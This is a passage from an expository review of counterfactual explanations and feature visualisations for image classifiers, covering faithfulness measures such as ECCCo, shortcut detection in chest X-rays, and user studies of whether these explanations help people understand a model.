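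*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) varied the strength of the shortcut. The researchers trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid, and made the angle of the X-ray a better predictor of the diagnosis for each successive classifier. They then generated counterfactuals in which only the angle was supposed to change. The predicted diagnosis changed in 11 percent of cases for the classifier with no planted bias and in 47 percent for the most biased one. On real images, all ten scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on a standard accuracy measure for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

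Some of the changes in the 11 percent may be errors of the method itself, caused by other details that the generator altered. The rise to 47 percent is harder to explain that way. The test requires someone to suspect first that the classifier uses the angle, whereas an open-ended counterfactual search might reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

### Faithful counterfactuals that look wrong

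Ordinary data has no planted answer, so researchers need another definition of a faithful counterfactual. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that classified more than 90 percent of MNIST digits correctly, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The search of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost identical to the original 9. A second method produced something like an adversarial example. A third, REVISE, searched the codes of a generative model and produced a much more convincing 7. The network was highly confident that all three were 7s, so checking its label cannot show which is the best explanation.

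Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real images of the target class. They call it faithful if it could have come from the images that the classifier itself has learned to associate with that class. To make this precise, they treat the classifier's score for a class as a measure of how likely each image is, so that

p(x given class y) is proportional to exp(score of y at x)

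They draw samples from this distribution by starting with a random input and repeatedly moving it towards a higher score while adding a little noise. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

ECCCo adds two penalties to the usual search. One penalises low scores for the target class, and the other penalises inputs for which the classifier cannot rule out several labels. ECCCo does not use a separate generator. The table shows results for tabular data on Californian housing; lower numbers are better.

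| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Wachter search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Wachter search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

The more faithful counterfactuals were much less plausible for the ordinary networks, but this conflict nearly disappeared for networks that had also learned what realistic records look like. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that an explanation should look sensible only if the model has learned something sensible. On this view, REVISE's convincing 7 may make a poor classifier seem better than it is.

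The evidence from images is weaker. On MNIST, unfaithfulness for the small network was 0.243 with ECCCo and 0.248 with REVISE. For a convolutional network, the two methods were equal to three decimal places. ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure, because it searches for high scores and the measure compares its results with samples that have high scores.

A more basic problem with the definition is that it depends on the overall level of a network's scores, while softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to every class's score for one image changes none of its probabilities, but under the formula above it makes that image about 22,000 times as likely relative to other images. Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities, and make identical decisions, for every possible input and still have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

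Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, used a version of ECCCo on small MNIST networks and found that its counterfactuals were more plausible for robust networks, and more plausible still for networks trained against stronger attacks. This fits earlier findings about robust classifiers. On the housing data, the benefit appeared near the decision boundary but not further beyond it.

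Plausible counterfactuals can also carry real information about a class. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with plausible counterfactuals instead of adversarial examples. Classifiers trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary images accurately and relied less on spurious correlations, so the edits must have contained features that help to recognise the target class. The original classifier may not have used all of these features, because the plausibility requirement could have introduced some of them.

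### What people learn from the images

Asking people whether an explanation image looks real tests only its plausibility, because an image can look real whether or not the classifier uses the features it shows. In one such test, reported in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated counterfactuals from real retinal images.

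Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked people which features a classifier used and checked their answers. They generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal built from eight blocks. Peekies have one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchies have it moved outwards. In a few pictures the legs were in between, and colour helped to predict the label. The shape of the blocks was also correlated with the label, but gave no extra help in these pictures.

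Because the researchers could change one attribute at a time, they could measure what the trained classifier responded to. Changing the legs flipped its decision 41.7 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for colour, 3.9 percent for block shape and 2.6 percent for the background. Background changes did not shift the score in a consistent direction, so the researchers counted the background as irrelevant.

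The classifier was an invertible network with a linear final step. To make a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues moved an image's representation along the final weights and ran the network backwards, so no separate generator or decoder could add content. One group of participants saw these counterfactuals. A second group saw a simple baseline of 50 ordinary pictures, arranged in five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example images. Everyone then said whether each of five attributes was relevant, so guessing would be right half the time. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers.

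| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures. They did help people find the colour bias, which is hard to spot in a grid because both animals come in both colours. They also led more people to think that the background mattered. In the counterfactuals, the background changed about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, as measured by another network trained for this purpose. Twenty-one participants noticed this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant.

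An exact inverse therefore did not prevent irrelevant changes to the image. It guarantees that the image has the altered representation, but moving the representation along the final weights can change several visible attributes at once, and viewers cannot tell which of them affected the decision.

Images made by activation maximisation, which searches for the image that most activates a unit, were also little better than ordinary photographs at helping people predict a unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked which copy would activate a given unit more. Some participants first saw nine synthetic images made for that unit, some saw photographs that strongly activated it, and some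 saw no examples.

Participants compared copies of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted the effect on a unit's response. They were right 68 percent of the time with synthetic images, 66 to 67 percent with the other kinds of example and 60 percent with no examples. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored 63 percent. The two lead researchers, who knew the task well, did best with natural photographs, scoring 73 percent, and scored 69 percent with synthetic images. The synthetic images, which were supposed to isolate what causes a unit's response, gave people little help with these predictions. The study used patches of one size and units from a single network, so it does not rule out a benefit in other tasks.

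People who saw no examples scored 60 percent, so a score that high doesn't require understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found the same problem in a related test, in which people choose which of two photographs excites a unit. When they replaced the most informative examples with photographs that excited the unit only moderately, participants still scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the wrong answer.

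Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They extracted features from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders and showed people a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps for each feature. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer, general-purpose models. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score, so feeling that a picture makes sense is a poor guide to whether one has understood the feature.

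The form of a counterfactual explanation may matter as well as its accuracy. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used tabular data to compare ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative value, with ones that give a range of values. The study also included a group that received no explanation. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model.
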